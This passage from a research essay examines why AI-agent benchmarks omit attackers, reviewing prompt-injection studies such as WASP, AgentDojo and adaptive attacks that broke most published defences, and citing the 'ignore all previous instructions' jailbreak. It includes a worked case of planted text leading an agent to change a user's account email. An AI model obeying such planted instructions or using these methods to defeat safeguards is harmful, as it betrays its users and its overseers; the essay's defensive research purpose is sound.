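Agents that do security work show a similar pattern. Most of them handle the stages of that work that give immediate, verifiable feedback, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This suggests that ease of measurement affects what researchers study, but it is only indirect evidence about why they leave out attacks.

### Separate communities

Capability researchers may leave out adversaries because they seldom work with anyone who would include them. If so, papers on capabilities and papers on attacks should appear in different venues, cite different work and share few authors.

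Some evidence suggests that security research and capability research are published in different places. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of mistakes in research on language models and security, collected 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Roughly half were about the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for jobs such as finding vulnerabilities. A capability researcher who follows only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would not have seen these papers there. Similarly, few of the papers on security agents that Nie and colleagues reviewed came from those three conferences. But *Chasing Shadows* didn't search the machine-learning conferences, so it can't show what share of security research appears in each place.

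The surveys that introduce newcomers to agent research also treat capability and security separately, so someone could read several on one and learn very little about the other. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), which traces research on agent security from 2022 to 2025, excluded papers whose main focus was not security. The survey of 274 papers used a similar rule. These rules are sensible for a survey of security, but they leave out any capability paper that includes an attack as a side experiment. Luo and colleagues complained that surveys of deep research agents cover only capability.

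Even security research is divided between studying threats to agents and using agents for security work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* lists eight earlier surveys, all of which cover threats to agents at least in part, but only one covers the use of agents for security work, and only partially. There was an incentive to find this gap, since it made the new survey look original. Still, the gap fits the earlier finding that people who build agents for security work rarely test what happens when someone attacks those agents.

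However, machine-learning conferences also publish work on attacks. The highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers in the study by Birhane and colleagues included work on adversarial training and new attacks, and the survey of 274 papers found some of its material by searching machine-learning conferences by hand. Chu searched the AI and machine-learning sections of arXiv as well as its security section. Many capability researchers could therefore find attack papers in the proceedings they already read. If there is a divide between the communities, some of it must be between groups that attend the same conferences.

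The most direct test would be to sample capability papers on agents that read outside text, count how many cite work on prompt injection, and check whether those that do are more likely to run an attack. Even a clear result would leave the direction of causation uncertain. Researchers might ignore attacks because a separate community studies them, or the communities might have separated because reviewers want each paper to have a single new contribution.

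### Who pays when an agent fails

The explanations so far concern authors, but a company that sells agents has other incentives. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He wrote that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

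Anderson then explains why a company might rationally sell an insecure product. In many information markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch. The first company to win a large share can keep it for years, so it makes sense to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract customers to a platform.

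Buyers often can't punish this because they can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the chances are equal will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a customer who can't recognise a secure product won't pay extra for one. Anderson and Moore conclude in a later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), that developers therefore get no reward for making their code stronger.

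Independent evaluation could help buyers, but how much depends on who pays for it. Under an older American scheme, the government tested products that it intended to use itself. Under later schemes, sellers hired the evaluator, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient one. Anderson reports being involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the later approach and finding none satisfactory.

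Testing also gives a defender little protection. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives the defender's figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours.) A developer who expects such a poor return may prefer to spend the money on new features. Anderson notes an important exception: a single fix can sometimes remove many bugs.

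Anderson later recounted in *Security Economics* that the argument helped start a research field that has begun to affect policy. But its original examples are banks, operating systems and smartcards, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy. The analogy partly fits. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the first loss is the user's mail or money. Buyers can seldom check how well a product resists attack, since few of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had public evidence of third-party testing. It is less clear who finally bears the loss, because that depends on contracts, refunds, insurance and court decisions. Evidence about these would show whether the argument's central premise holds for agents.

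At least some developers see a benefit in measuring security, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument. Most of the products in the index had a bug bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities. Anthropic now publishes detailed attack results, including some poor ones for its own models, and compares its models with competitors' on the same attacks. Such comparisons partly remedy the used-car problem, because they let a developer with a more secure product prove it. Companies may publish them to satisfy business customers, to protect their reputation, or because their staff care about safety.

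Anderson's argument also has little direct bearing on academic papers, whose authors usually have no product to sell, though corporate involvement in research is a possible link. Among the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, and the share with corporate ties, including funding, rose from 45% to 79%. They describe this influence as consistent with the values they found, but they did not show that companies caused authors to adopt those values. Companies might also bring security expertise that university groups lack, which would make their papers more likely to consider adversaries.

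### Which explanation has the best evidence?

For research papers, the best-supported explanation is that publication rewards performance and novelty, mainly because researchers have counted what authors emphasise in large samples of papers. This explanation fits the evidence best if those rewards lead researchers to publish attacks as separate papers. The rapid growth of agent security makes it hard to argue that the field simply does not value research on adversaries.

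A close second among the explanations is that attack tests require extra runs and make comparison difficult. The evidence for both problems comes from agents rather than from older kinds of machine learning. But a small attack test is feasible, and without evidence about how authors decide, we can't tell how often these problems are the reason they skip it. The two explanations also reinforce each other, since a team is more likely to do 600 extra runs if it expects reviewers to care about the result.

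The separation of research communities ranks third as an explanation. Both it and the reward for novelty would lead to many attack papers and few attacks in capability papers, so that pattern doesn't favor either explanation. Some signs of separate conferences and surveys suggest a split, but the work on adversaries at NeurIPS and ICML is evidence against a complete one.

Market incentives are the weakest explanation for papers, but they probably matter more for products. A company that sells agents doesn't need a reviewer's approval and can often afford the tests, so the other explanations apply to it less well. However, the AI Agent Index provides evidence about what companies publish rather than what they test.

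The cash-machine example comes closest to an experiment, because countries had different rules about who paid for fraud but used broadly similar technology, though they may also have differed in other ways that affected fraud. A comparable test for agents would need a change in liability, reviewing or the price of attack tests that affected only some developers or authors.

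## When is it good science to test agents without an adversary?

Incentives may explain why researchers leave adversaries out, but researchers also have scientific reasons for doing so, and some of them are good.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new planning method helps an agent finish long tasks. They run the agent with and without the method on the same tasks, with no adversary, and success rises from 60% to 70%. If the tasks had also contained instructions planted by an attacker, a rise from 40% to 45% would be harder to interpret. The method might have improved the agent's planning or made the agent more suspicious of strange text. It might also have improved planning a lot while making the agent easier to hijack.

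Security researchers need runs without attacks for the same reason. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of web agents, reports that an agent based on GPT-4o completed 82% of its users' tasks while under attack. The same agent completed only 19% of ordinary WebArena tasks on the same two sites with no attack. It scored higher under attack because the researchers had chosen easy user tasks for *WASP*, so comparing the two figures can't show how many failures the attacks caused.

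A clean score is also a ceiling. In the notation used earlier, if the attacker's options A include adding nothing, then for every task

lowest R(task, E + δ) for any δ in A ≤ R(task, E).

Apart from random variation between runs, an agent's worst-case success rate can't be higher than its success rate without an adversary. If an agent completes only 20% of shopping tasks on honest websites, researchers don't need to attack it to know that it isn't ready for dishonest ones. It makes sense to test capability first and use skilled attackers only on agents that pass.

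People treat a clean score as a forecast, but an agent that scores 80% without an adversary could score anywhere from 0% to 80% in the worst case. The planning team can say that its method added ten points on clean tasks, but that test would not justify saying in the abstract that the agent is ready to manage an inbox. Even the ranking of two agents may not hold under attack. In AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a clear lead over Claude 3 Opus on clean tasks, but the lead disappeared when the agents were attacked.

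### Leaving attacks to specialists

Capability researchers can also argue that they would be bad at attacking agents. The AgentDojo results showed that a badly worded attack can make a vulnerable agent look secure, and publishing such a result could mislead readers more than stating that nobody had tested security. On this view, capability researchers should measure capability and leave security testing to people who attack systems for a living.

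This division of labour works only if the specialists attack the same agent, and separate security benchmarks seldom allow that. An agent is more than its model, because the software around the model decides what it sees, what it remembers and what it can do. WASP's results show how much such details can matter:

- OpenAI's o1 model abandoned the user's task for the attacker's in 86% of cases when the description of its abilities was in a "system" message, and in 58% when the same description was in a "developer" message.
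- A warning in the prompt against obeying instructions on web pages lowered the rate for GPT-4o from 32% to 17%.
- GPT-4o-mini went from 35% to 54% when the researchers switched to software that labelled web pages as low-priority text, which OpenAI had trained the model to distrust.

The last result is the opposite of what the designers of such a defence would want, although the two versions also differed in how much the agent remembered. A security score for "GPT-4o-mini" is therefore weak evidence of how secure a particular agent built on it is.

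*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, recommends reporting task performance and attack outcomes together. It also recommends reporting the versions of the model and surrounding software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary, which separates sources the agent should obey from those it should not. If a capability team publishes a runnable agent with these details, specialists can attack that agent later. Without them, anyone who tests security later will usually be testing a different system.

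### Agents too weak to hijack

Another argument for waiting is that attacks on a clumsy agent mostly measure its clumsiness. WASP provides the best evidence for this.

Evtimov and colleagues used replicas of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could write posts and comments but could not change the page layout or look inside the agent. The researchers wrote 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting a project or giving an outsider access to it. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks and delivered each attack in two ways, making 84 cases.

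In one case, the user asked a GPT-4o agent to upvote a post. The planted text claimed that the upvote function had moved and gave a link. The link led to the user's account settings, and its URL contained an instruction to change the account's email address. The agent entered the attacker's email address, saved the change and stopped.

Attacks rarely led the agent to achieve the attacker's goal. A language model judged whether each attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved that goal.

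| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling software | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard web software | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, standard web software | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, the same with a warning | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, desktop software | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, desktop software | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
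| o1, tool-calling software | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across the agents tested, attacks partially succeeded in 17% to 86% of cases and fully succeeded in 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". When they reviewed one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand, they found that it took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half of cases. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, and often got confused and clicked on something irrelevant.

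They also conclude that more capable agents complete more attacks. Most of the table is weak evidence for this, because the agents ran on different software and the weaker ones completed only between zero and five attacks each. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o-mini and o1 on the tool-calling software. Attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 cases, none of which ended in a completed attack, while o1 was diverted in 72 and completed the attack in 14. Since o1 also completed more than twice as many of the users' tasks, greater competence plausibly explains the difference.

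An attack test on GPT-4o-mini that recorded only completed attacks would have given a perfect result that was useless for judging the model's successors. This gives some support to the argument for waiting. But a test that also recorded diversions would have exposed the problem early, when the agents were not yet capable enough to do much damage.

The figures for o1 also show how attacks could succeed more often as agents improve. It finished about 19% of the attacks that diverted it (14 of 72). If a later agent were diverted just as often but finished 90% of those attacks, the attacker would succeed 77% of the time (0.857 × 0.9). To keep the attacker's success rate at o1's 17%, developers would have to cut the diversion rate from 86% to about 19%.

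Agents have already lost much of this accidental protection. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, indirect injection against robot-controlling agents succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across all five model settings. For GPT-6 Astra, the success rate across all kinds of test case rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. The low rates described earlier for Claude Opus 5 show that a capable agent can also resist most attacks, but only an attack test can show whether a particular agent does.

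WASP itself may understate the danger. One of its user tasks is to comment on an issue "saying we are working on it", which an agent can do without reading the description that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this task with one in which the right comment depends on the description. It also gives the attacker's issues less suspicious titles than the original "A note from a gentleman thief".

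Researchers also disagree about which of WASP's two rates to use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a successful attack, as a precaution. By that standard, o1 fails 86% of the time, compared with 17% by the stricter one. The higher rate is a better guide to future agents, and the lower rate is a better guide to the harm o1 would have done.

### Attackers who exist mainly in papers

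A more damaging objection is that the attackers in academic papers are unlike real ones. If that is true, capability researchers lose little by ignoring the academic ones.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made this case for machine learning in general. A gradient measures how a model's output changes with small changes in its input. An attacker who can see inside the model can use it to find a tiny alteration that produces a wrong answer. Many papers study such attacks, but Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that anyone had used one.

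The researchers then obtained data from a company whose machine-learning system detects phishing pages. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that criminals have known for decades.

The same team reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as research on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and only three of those gave any cost in money. Papers usually measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the target, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied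 on their knowledge of phishing.

The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is stronger than the paper's evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, because a victim sees the strange input but not how it was produced.

Surveys of practitioners support the same conclusion. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. About 17% had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack specific to machine learning. Two of those five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

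For a second survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could reach in their systems. For attacks that alter a model's inputs, the answers were:

| What the attacker needs | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|
| To submit inputs and see the model's internals | 4.1% |
| To submit inputs, without access to the model | 34.6% |

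They conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". For example, eight of 11 attacks that work without access to the model's internals needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because systems that allow unlimited queries are also open to those attacks. Counting every system that allows at least 100 queries raises the share to about 29%.

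The survey does not support ignoring attackers altogether. All six types of attack it covered were possible against some respondents' systems. Its figures also depend on what practitioners knew and chose to report, and most respondents' companies were in Europe or North America.

Defending against unrealistic attackers can waste money. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) examines software that watches network traffic for intruders. Outsiders normally can't see how the software classifies their traffic, so they have no feedback to learn from, and any change they make to the traffic must not break the intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks in this field are expensive and bring little benefit.

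Some agent researchers have made the same complaint about their own field. Evtimov and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a shop's whole checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, criticises earlier work that lets the attacker change the agent's environment at will.

### Attacks in plain language

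The objection is much weaker when the attack is a sentence in an email. The sender needs no gradients, no access to the model and no expertise in machine learning. The second survey by Grosse and colleagues also provides little evidence about email assistants, because the researchers did not recruit people who worked only with ready-made systems such as ChatGPT.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker picks the easiest method that works. This is a reason to doubt that attackers will use gradients against image classifiers and traffic monitors, but also a reason to expect them to plant text for agents to read, since writing a paragraph takes almost no effort. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had already examined a widely used commercial system in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) and concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than the ones in most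 papers, and just as hard to stop.

Practitioners' reasons for dismissing academic attacks sometimes support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of companies, a security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and named spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to the victim) as a top threat. An email written to mislead an agent is much closer to spearphishing than to a gradient attack. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), seven of 15 practitioners doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. But one described ordinary criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to commit fraud and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

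Simple attacks also work. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six leading models with text that used persuasion techniques. The text diverted them in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

Attacks written in plain language may also be difficult to defend against in principle. An agent can't ignore every request in an email, because users want it to act on some, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that attackers succeed by changing the context in which the agent judges whether an action is appropriate, so separating instructions from data will not be enough for more powerful agents. Agents had trouble with such judgements even without an attacker. When one message contained two requests, they treated permission for one as permission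 for the other in up to 65% of cases.

The objection is partly right. WASP's main results all use planted text that refers to the user's exact task, which a stranger posting on a forum would rarely know. WASP also includes a version written without this knowledge, which is the more realistic test of an opportunistic attacker. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how often attacks occur, and planted instructions appear to be rare on randomly chosen web pages. These are good reasons to test a more realistic attacker and to state how often the agent is likely to meet one, but poor reasons to leave attackers out of the tests.

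### What a clean result can support

A reader can judge whether a claim needs an attack test by adding the words "even if someone who wants the agent to fail wrote part of what it reads". If the claim is meant to hold with those words added, it needs an attack test, but if it was never meant to cover that case, a benign test may be enough.

| Claim | Does a benign result support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can do tasks of this kind | Yes |
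| The new planning method helps on these tasks | Yes, for clean inputs |
| The agent is not good enough for this job | Yes, since attacks would rarely improve it |
| This agent is a better choice than that one for handling email | No, because attacks can reverse the ranking |
| The agent can be trusted with these tasks on the open web | No |

The added words make little difference for a sealed-off agent such as the theorem prover mentioned earlier. Its clean score may fairly predict how it will do in use, if the researchers have also checked that it proved the theorems rather than fooling the proof checker.

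## Has machine learning gone through this before?

This has happened at least four times. Spam filters, intrusion detectors, image classifiers and chat models all came into use before researchers had an agreed way to test them against attackers. Image research is the only one of these fields where most authors clearly adopted a demanding test, and those authors were proposing defences.

| System | Capability | First published attack | First accepted norm for evaluation |
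|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters that learn | Late 1990s | 2004 | No clear date, though a taxonomy of attacks appeared in 2006 |
| Intrusion detectors that learn | Late 1980s | By 2002 | Guidance in 2010, with no sign of general uptake by 2020 |
| Image classifiers (deep networks) | 2012 | 2013 | A guide in 2019, and adaptive tests of nearly all new defences by 2020 |
| Chat models | 2020–2022 | 2022 | None by October 2025 |
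| Agents | 2022–2023 | February 2023 | None by October 2025 |

The capability dates are approximate. A norm counts as accepted here if most new papers follow it, not merely if someone has proposed it.

### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

A simple spam filter learns a weight for each word from messages that people have labelled. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than some limit. Suppose the limit is 5, "prize" has a weight of 4 and "claim" has a weight of 3. A message with both words scores 7, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" and "minutes", each with a weight of −2, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

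*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the first publication on adversarial attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by changing the emails. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. Spammers had probably found similar tricks already. Testing a filter on old spam would not have exposed the weakness, because spammers wrote those messages before the filter existed.

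Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2006. Serban and colleagues judge it comprehensive enough to cover the later attacks on image classifiers, but complain that recent papers on deep neural networks seem unaware of this work and overlook threat modelling. If they are right, image researchers who left out threat models could have found them in the older literature.

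Intrusion detectors watch a computer or network for break-ins. Many learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. By 2002, researchers had shown that an intruder could imitate normal activity closely enough to avoid the alarm. In 2010, Sommer and Paxson criticised how researchers evaluated these systems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) credits them with pointing out unrealistic baselines and the gap between unusual and malicious activity.

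These systems are hard to judge because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and sees 100 harmless events for every attack. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. The same arithmetic applies to detectors that screen web pages for an agent. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 10,000 harmless pages to catch those eight.

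### Image classifiers and 32 defences

Deep networks became much better than earlier systems at recognising images in 2012. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could make such a network misclassify it, although a person would see no difference. Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks the same year. The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y

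where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The bars stand for a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. A program can solve this approximately by following the gradient, taking many small steps in the direction that makes the classifier's error larger.

Researchers proposed many defences, including detectors for altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about the detector, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

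One of the ten defences trained the classifier to put altered images in a category of their own. The defence caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program on the protected classifier instead of the unprotected one. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger.

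A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which scramble the signal an attack program follows to find altered images that fool the classifier. Those images still existed, but the usual program could no longer find them.

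For example, some defences cleaned up each image with a step g that has no usable gradient. Because g leaves the image almost unchanged, an attacker can pretend that it does nothing when calculating the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x).

With this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs that the defences' developers could have checked. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture, so any failure means that something is wrong with the attack. Another is that random guessing finds successful alterations that the gradient-based attack misses.

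The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training process. Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters to minimise the average error on normal images. Adversarial training instead minimises

average over images of the largest error(x + δ, y) for any allowed δ

so the network trains on the worst alteration that the program can find at each stage. The better of the two defences kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. An ordinary network gets about 95% of those images right when nobody attacks it.

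Researchers then began to test their defences much more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also broke all 13 of the recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS defences they examined, although almost all of these had been through adaptive tests.

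A common mistake was to test a new defence with an attack designed for an earlier one and call the attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't show how often image defences fail in general.

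### The norms that image researchers adopted

The guide that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 turned this experience into a checklist. Besides a precise threat model, it asks authors to:

- assume that the attacker knows how the defence works;
- attack the complete defence rather than a part of it;
- report accuracy without an attack;
- check that adaptive attacks do better than all others;
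- describe every attack, including its settings.

Other researchers soon took up the checklist. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* repeats the rule that researchers proposing a defence should always define a threat model, so that reviewers and attackers know which tests are fair. Its example specifies the attacker's access to the model, the method of attack and the largest permitted change to the image.

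Authors can evidently complete the checklist without providing what it asks for. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item, but under "state a precise threat model" it mostly lists components that its defence doesn't have, such as a detector. It doesn't set out there what the attacker wants, knows or can change.

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of automatic attacks that need no tuning, and Croce and colleagues released RobustBench, a standard benchmark for comparing how well classifiers resist attack. These tools made comparisons easier and gave researchers less room to choose a weak attack. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning for each defence. On that view, a good RobustBench score should be only a minimum requirement for a new defence. *Advances in adversarial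 attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) similarly describes adaptive testing as a convention that was spreading fast but still guaranteed nothing.

The first guide came about six years after the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, and adaptive testing became nearly universal about a year later. These norms mainly made the field's reported results more believable. The classifiers themselves improved much less than the tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up under attack, but it works poorly with large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration. Defences with mathematical guarantees typically cover only changes too small for a person to see, and they need a lot of computing power.

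### Chat models and the return of fixed tests

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model break its developer's rules. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, report that simply telling the model to ignore all previous instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. The trick slightly predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. It can't have worked every time in every setting, because GPT-4o followed a similar order in only 5.4% of AgentDojo's cases, where the order came from planted text rather than the user.

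Williams-King and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers block one trick and users find another, such as making the same request in a different language. They compare it with memory errors in the programming languages C and C++, where data from an attacker can overwrite values that control the program. Such errors still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities after decades of research. The lasting remedies are to use a programming language that prevents them or to prove mathematically that the code is safe. This is an argument by analogy, but it gives a reason to doubt that blocking known prompts can solve the problem.

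Researchers who proposed defences for chat models often tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible explanation. A program that needs little computation usually finds better attacks on image classifiers than a person can. Researchers built similar programs to attack language models, but these were slow, needed a lot of computation and were less effective. One well-known program takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to write a 20-token addition to a prompt. Many researchers therefore reused prompts that had worked on older models or ran a general-purpose program with limited computation.

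Nasr and colleagues call the state of adaptive testing for language models "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the count by Tramèr and colleagues, which found almost no adaptive testing of image defences as late as 2017. The comparison makes more sense if it is about the attack programs, because a standard, unadapted program was a fairly serious test for an image classifier but is often a weak one for a language model.

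### Agents

Indirect prompt injection was already public when researchers released the main capability benchmarks for agents. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in February 2023. WebArena, SWE-bench and GAIA appeared later that year, and OSWorld appeared in 2024. In 2012, by contrast, nobody had yet shown image researchers that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Defences for agents followed, with similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Three detect suspicious text, four change what the model reads, and one retrains the model. The researchers used 100 cases from InjecAgent, half attempting to cause direct harm and half attempting to steal data. They tested all eight defences on an agent built on the small model Vicuna-7B and six of them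 on one built on Llama3-8B.

Without a defence, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, one of them from 56% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then optimised a separate attack for each defence, and every defence failed in more than half of the cases. In nearly every comparison, the adapted attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks had against undefended ones.

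Adapting the attacks to each defence made them much more effective. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but only 1% of the adapted ones. Another defence paraphrases outside text. Against the Llama agent with this defence, optimised attacks succeeded 8% of the time when they ignored the paraphrasing and 54% of the time when they took it into account.

The attackers in this study had access to the internals of the model and the defence, which few outsiders have with a commercial product. The models were small even for 2025, and Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences or measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary tasks. The study is good evidence that the original tests were too easy, but we can't infer much from it about how often a criminal would succeed against a current agent.

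*The Attacker Moves Second* appeared in October 2025 and has a broader scope. It is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose whichever of four methods they thought most likely to work: following gradients, training a language model to write attacks, searching through variations, or having people write attacks. The attacks by people came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

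| Kind of defence | Defences examined | How often the adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the rest |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

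Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an attack that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and having the full details raised that to 95%.

In a subset of cases that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, in all of them. So a defence can withstand a good automatic attack and still fail against human attackers. This doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the program, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

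The rates in the table aren't comparable with each other, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's procedure, and some of the tests involved no agent. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take. Detectors may still be worth having, because they stop some careless attackers.

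### Why a fixed attack gives the wrong answer

Testing against a fixed attack can only underestimate the worst case described earlier, in which the attacker uses whatever works best. The underestimate tends to be large because authors usually know the fixed attack while designing the defence. Suppose 100 wordings of an attack all work on an undefended agent, and 20 of them are in a public dataset. The authors train a detector on those 20, and it learns to block them and half of the other 80. The attack success rate on the public dataset is then 0%, but 40 wordings still work and the attacker needs only one.

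In every episode, defences were first tested largely against attacks that had not been adapted to them. Old spam contained no words chosen to lower the new filter's score. The standard attack on image classifiers followed a gradient that the defence had scrambled. Lists of old jailbreaks contained prompts developers had already blocked. Even in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran between language models, the defending models looked safe until the attackers could revise their first attempt.

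The same kind of table can now be drawn up for defences as for the systems they protect.

| Study | What it examined | Defences | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detectors for altered images | 10 | 10 |
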